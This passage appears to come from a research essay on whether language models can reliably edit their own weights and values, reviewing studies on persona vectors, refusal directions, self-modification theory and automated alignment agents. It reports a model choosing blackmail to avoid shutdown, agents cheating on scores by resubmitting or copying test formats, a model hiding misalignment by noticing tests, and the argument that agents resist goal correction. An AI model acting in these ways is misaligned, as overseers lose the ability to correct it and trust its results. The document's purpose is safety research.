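| Naming | The model read its graded answers and their statistics | It found weights far larger than the rest |
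| Locating | It compared activations and tested edits at different layers | It compared the output matrices |
| Writing | It weakened directions or shifted a type of weight | It limited the size of large weights |
| Checking | It ran paired tests | It ran paired tests |

The model read its activations and weights as data, as an outside researcher would. The strong claim that a model needs introspection to make a targeted edit to itself therefore fails for faults with a measurable score. The transcripts can't rule out that the model introspected silently when it chose where to look, but the same methods work where introspection is impossible, as on the damaged copy and on unrelated networks. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%.

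The score was important because it gave the model feedback on what was going wrong and whether each edit helped. The program computed it by grading the practice problems against reference answers. The corrupted matrix was also unusually easy to recognise, because the damage was visible in the weights.

In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra small damaged networks to repair, with at most 50 runs of a network in each case. Astra succeeded in all 59 cases where the weights alone determined the right repair, but in only 25 of 79 where success depended on real data it couldn't see. A habit that appears only on certain texts is closer to the second situation. It may still leave a readable trace, since Claude Opus 5.5 picked out a sycophantic version of a small model from its weights in all six attempts, a task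 Astra had failed.

### The missing comparison

Fan and colleagues do not compare self-editing with editing by another model of equal ability, so their experiments do not test the weak claim and cannot show whether the 27B model's access to itself helped it choose better edits. A swap test would need many sessions for each editor, because the 27B model's own results ranged from no edit to a gain of 6.6 points.

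The study also has no comparison with random edits. This matters most for the edit in session 8, which a program could have found by trying a few values for each type of weight. In *Self-WSP*, the best of 352 single random edits raised the small model's GSM8K score from about 12% to 22.3%. Most random edits had no clear effect or did harm, but a search can succeed if only a few help. Random edits might do worse on the 27B model, which finished about two-thirds of its answers before editing and so had less to gain from a lucky change.

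As of early December 2026, about two weeks after the paper's date, we know of no independent replication of the 27B sessions. *Self-WSP* is the closest test, but it doesn't show whether the 27B model's measurements led it to better edits than a blind search would have found.

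## When the thing to be edited is a value

The 27B model could tell whether an edit helped because the program graded its mathematics answers against a key. Nobody has such a key for values like honesty or care for users, which are dispositions that affect what a model aims for or treats as acceptable in many kinds of situation. Writing the change is no harder for a value than for a reasoning loop, since the formulas are the same. Noticing the fault and checking the edit are much harder, and locating the value is harder if it doesn't lie along a single direction. Someone also has to judge which version of the value is better, and a self-editing model would make that judgment using the values it already has.

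### Tests that cover only part of a value

A program can measure looping by counting the answers that run out of tokens. Honesty is harder to measure because researchers have to choose situations in which a model might lie, and a model that is honest in all of them can still lie elsewhere.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), Anthropic tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, in all of which the assistant behaved well, lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

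But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

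Training generalized better with a different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, Sonnet 4 improved as much on the test as it had with about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it did better in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as actions. Value training can therefore generalize, but the test score alone would not have distinguished the two datasets.

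Lindsey gave a less hopeful general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at noticing that it was being evaluated. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate may be higher.

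The paired test shows whether an edit changed the score, but not whether the score reflects the value. Rare failures are also hard to detect. Suppose a model deceives users in 1 of 1,000 conversations. A check on 256 conversations, the number of reserved problems in Fan and colleagues' sessions, would contain no deception 77% of the time. It would take about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and many more to measure whether an edit had reduced the rate.

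### Directions for traits, and their side effects

The best-known attempt to locate character traits is *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A language model takes a trait's name and a short description, and writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The researchers run the target model with both kinds of instruction, then subtract its average activations on the discouraged answers from those on the encouraged ones. They mainly study "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

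When fine-tuning changed a model's character, the shift in its activations along a trait's vector correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with the change in that trait. However, fine-tuning meant to induce one trait often strengthened others too. Steering against a trait after fine-tuning weakened it but could also lower the model's scores on general knowledge.

Steering *towards* the trait during fine-tuning did less damage. The added vector already supplies the trait, so the weights need to change less to produce it. The researchers then remove the vector when training ends. This can prevent a new fault, but it doesn't remove one that a model already has.

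Refusal now looks more complex in structure than it once did. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the activations of 13 open models largely stopped them refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal independently, as well as whole regions of activation space with the same effect. They also showed that editing one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular, because later layers combine them.

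Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Steering along the refusal direction made models refuse without changing whether they represented the request as harmful. An editor that strengthened this direction could therefore raise a safety score without changing how the model represents harm. A model might similarly have separate directions for whether a statement is false and for whether to say it, in which case only changing the second would make the model more honest.

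*Steer2Edit*, which turns steering vectors into weight edits, has a guarantee against one kind of side effect. Sun and colleagues prove that if an edit must leave a component's output unchanged in every direction perpendicular to the steering vector, it can change that output only along the vector. But the guarantee covers only the component's own output. If the honesty vector also contains some bluntness, the edit will change both.

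The method edits only components whose alignment with the vector exceeds a cutoff, so it suits a trait that depends on a few strong components. If a value were spread thinly over hundreds of components, most of them would fall below the cutoff, and lowering it would mean editing much more of the network.

Partial edits can still help. In IWIBench, outside editors closed about half of the gap in resisting false suggestions. But resisting a wrong sum is only one part of honesty, and we know of no direction that captures the whole value.

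### The circularity problem

Suppose a model has found a possible edit to one of its values and must decide whether to keep it. The argument that it cannot do this reliably runs as follows:

1. To keep or reject the edit, the model must judge whether the edited version would be better.
2. No score fully settles this, so the model has to rely partly on its own values.
3. These include the value it is editing, or others that the same training shaped.
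4. If the value is flawed, the judgement may share the flaw.
5. The model's approval is therefore weak evidence that the edit is an improvement.

A model that flatters could keep this flaw without intending to protect it. It might read its edited copy's blunt reviews, judge them unkind and reject the edit. It might also never propose the edit, because it classifies exaggerated praise as ordinary politeness.

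A model's approval is useful only if it approves a larger share of good edits than of bad ones. Imagine 100 proposed edits, of which 20 are improvements. A sound judge that approves 90% of the improvements and 10% of the others would approve 18 good edits and 8 bad ones, so 69% of the edits it approved would be good. A judge with the flaw might approve 30% of the improvements and 60% of the others. It would then approve 6 good edits and 48 bad ones, so 11% would be good, compared with 20% if edits were picked at random.

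Anthropic ran into a mild form of this problem. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training transcripts with a preference model, a network that scores answers during training, the result was even worse than the drop from 22% to 15%. They believe the preference model, like Claude, was a poor judge of appropriate behavior in these dilemmas.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

The flaw could also survive because the model acts to preserve it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that most goal-directed systems would try to preserve their goals. One of his examples is an agent that loves books and could be altered to enjoy burning them. Destroying books is terrible by the agent's present standards, and the pleasure its altered self would take in burning them doesn't count, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent the change.

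Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). A utility function u gives each possible future a number for how good it is. An agent that considers replacing u with u′ can evaluate the change in different ways:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores the future with whichever utility function it will have by then. It does best by adopting one that every outcome satisfies.
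- An **ignorant** agent fails to foresee that the change will alter its later behavior, so it may change its goals by accident.
- A **realistic** agent foresees its altered behavior but scores the results with its present utility function.

The realistic agent compares two expected values:

E[u(future) if its later self pursues u]

E[u(future) if its later self pursues u′]

A later self that pursues u will usually satisfy u at least as well as one that pursues something else, so the agent has no reason to switch. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless only for agents of this kind. "Harmless" here means that the agent keeps pursuing its original goal, which is good only if that goal was right. If it was wrong, the same reasoning makes the agent resist correction.

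Language models don't have an explicit utility function, so it is uncertain how far the argument applies to them, but they can reproduce its reasoning. In one transcript from *Teaching Claude Why*, a model decides on blackmail because being decommissioned would stop it from serving its goal. The prompt had assigned that goal in a fictional scenario, so the transcript is not evidence that models have stable goals of their own that they would defend against an edit.

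### Improving by one's own standards

The usual reply is that an agent can want to change a trait because it conflicts with the agent's other values. A model may want to help people write better essays and discover that its flattery prevents this. Removing the flattery serves its present goals, so even a realistic agent would approve. Omohundro also allowed for exceptions, including agents whose goals are about their own goals. A model that wanted to have good values, whatever those turned out to be, would have a reason to correct its current ones.

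Kutasov and colleagues' advice dataset is some evidence for this reply. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted answers to users' dilemmas, then reread each conversation next to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and rewrote its answer to fit. Sonnet 4 originally misbehaved in more than a fifth of the test's dilemmas. Training on the rewritten answers reduced this to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting. So the model could write data that almost eliminated its own misbehavior on the test.

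This weakens the fourth premise of the circularity argument. Sonnet 4 did better when reviewing against a written standard than when acting as an agent under pressure, so the flaw did not affect its judgement equally in both roles. But people wrote the standard and ran the tests. They also chose Sonnet 4 to write the data, because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they wanted to remove.

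Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, suggests that an AI system might improve its own values by reflection, even if they weren't yet very good, provided it cared enough about being aligned and was honest enough with itself that its changes tended to go in the right direction. Cotton-Barratt compares this to meditation rather than to operating on one's own brain. It is hard to be confident that a system starts out in that condition, because one that lacked the necessary honesty could still sincerely report that it had it.

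### What introspection could add

Motives are hard to tell apart with behavioral tests. A model that is honest because it cares about users may give the same answers as one that is honest because it suspects a test, but the two will behave differently once the second thinks nobody is checking. If a model could accurately report why it had been honest, an editor would learn about a fault that didn't show up in the test scores. This is the best argument for introspection in self-editing, because outputs can give fewer clues about values than about anything else a model might edit.

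The case has become more pressing because models' written reasoning may show less of their thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Someone who reads only a model's written reasoning would miss any motive the model didn't write down.

However, researchers used a steering vector, rather than asking the model, to uncover Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Tools can reveal some hidden motives too, provided someone suspects the motive and has a direction that represents it in the model's activations.

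Self-reports about values also have weaknesses that matter less for injected concepts. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models made more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. Developers train models on descriptions of the character the models are supposed to have, so a model can learn to describe good motives whether or not it has them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, even after training on documents about the constitution. The gap persisted in Opus 4.5. It is unclear which answer better predicts behavior, so an editor wouldn't know which one to use.

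A confabulated report would mislead the editor about what to change. If a model wrongly reported that it was honest only to please its developers, an editor might weaken a direction for pleasing developers and damage the model's cooperation with legitimate instructions. If it wrongly reported a good motive, the editor would stop looking for a bad one. When the value in question is honesty, the report also depends on the same disposition the editor is trying to check.

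We think such reports are more useful as hypotheses to test than as conclusions. If a model reports, "I answered carefully because this looked like a test," researchers can weaken its awareness of testing and see whether its answers change. Given the error rates for detecting injected concepts, most such reports could be false, so an editor should not change a value based on one alone.

### Outside tests and human confirmation

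Another way to avoid the circle is to judge improvements with something other than the edited model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed training methods and data instead of editing weights directly. Each attempt trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.

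For each test, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed, much as IWIBench does. It then combined the scores from the three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is 0. A method therefore had to improve on every test to score above 0. The table gives the best results.

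| Fault | Behavior | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Saying what the model privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting demographic groups affect the content | 60% |
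| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers without knowledge | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The faults involved different models and tests, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the top methods also did better in audits where another model invented new conversations. Results from optimizing for a single test did not generalize, which fits Anthropic's experience with its dilemmas.

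About 74% of the methods used training data that the faulty model had generated. A faulty model can thus supply material for its own correction if someone else sets the target and does the scoring. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias through automated fine-tuning.

Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The agents mostly resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but some copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported as best involved cheating. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection,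 and a model protecting one of its own values might try harder.

In a test closer to self-editing, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts had used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the audit covered the same faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, the result doesn't establish that the edited and released versions had similar values in general.

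An outside editor avoids judging its own values, but a model from the same developer may share some of the edited model's flaws. The editor also needs a way to measure the fault. Chen and colleagues note that an unknown or rare fault has no benchmark on which an agent could improve, and Cotton-Barratt thinks designing such measures is often the hardest part of this research.

Fan and colleagues call for people to confirm each model that a self-edit produces, although they also imagine models that keep upgrading themselves throughout their lifetimes. In their own sessions, the model decided whether to submit an edit. Human confirmation would mean that the edit was not judged solely by the values being repaired. But it would add little if the person saw only the scores that the model had used to choose the edit. A reviewer would learn more by comparing the original and edited models on tests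 that the model had never seen when it made the edit, especially tests of situations unlike those that prompted it.
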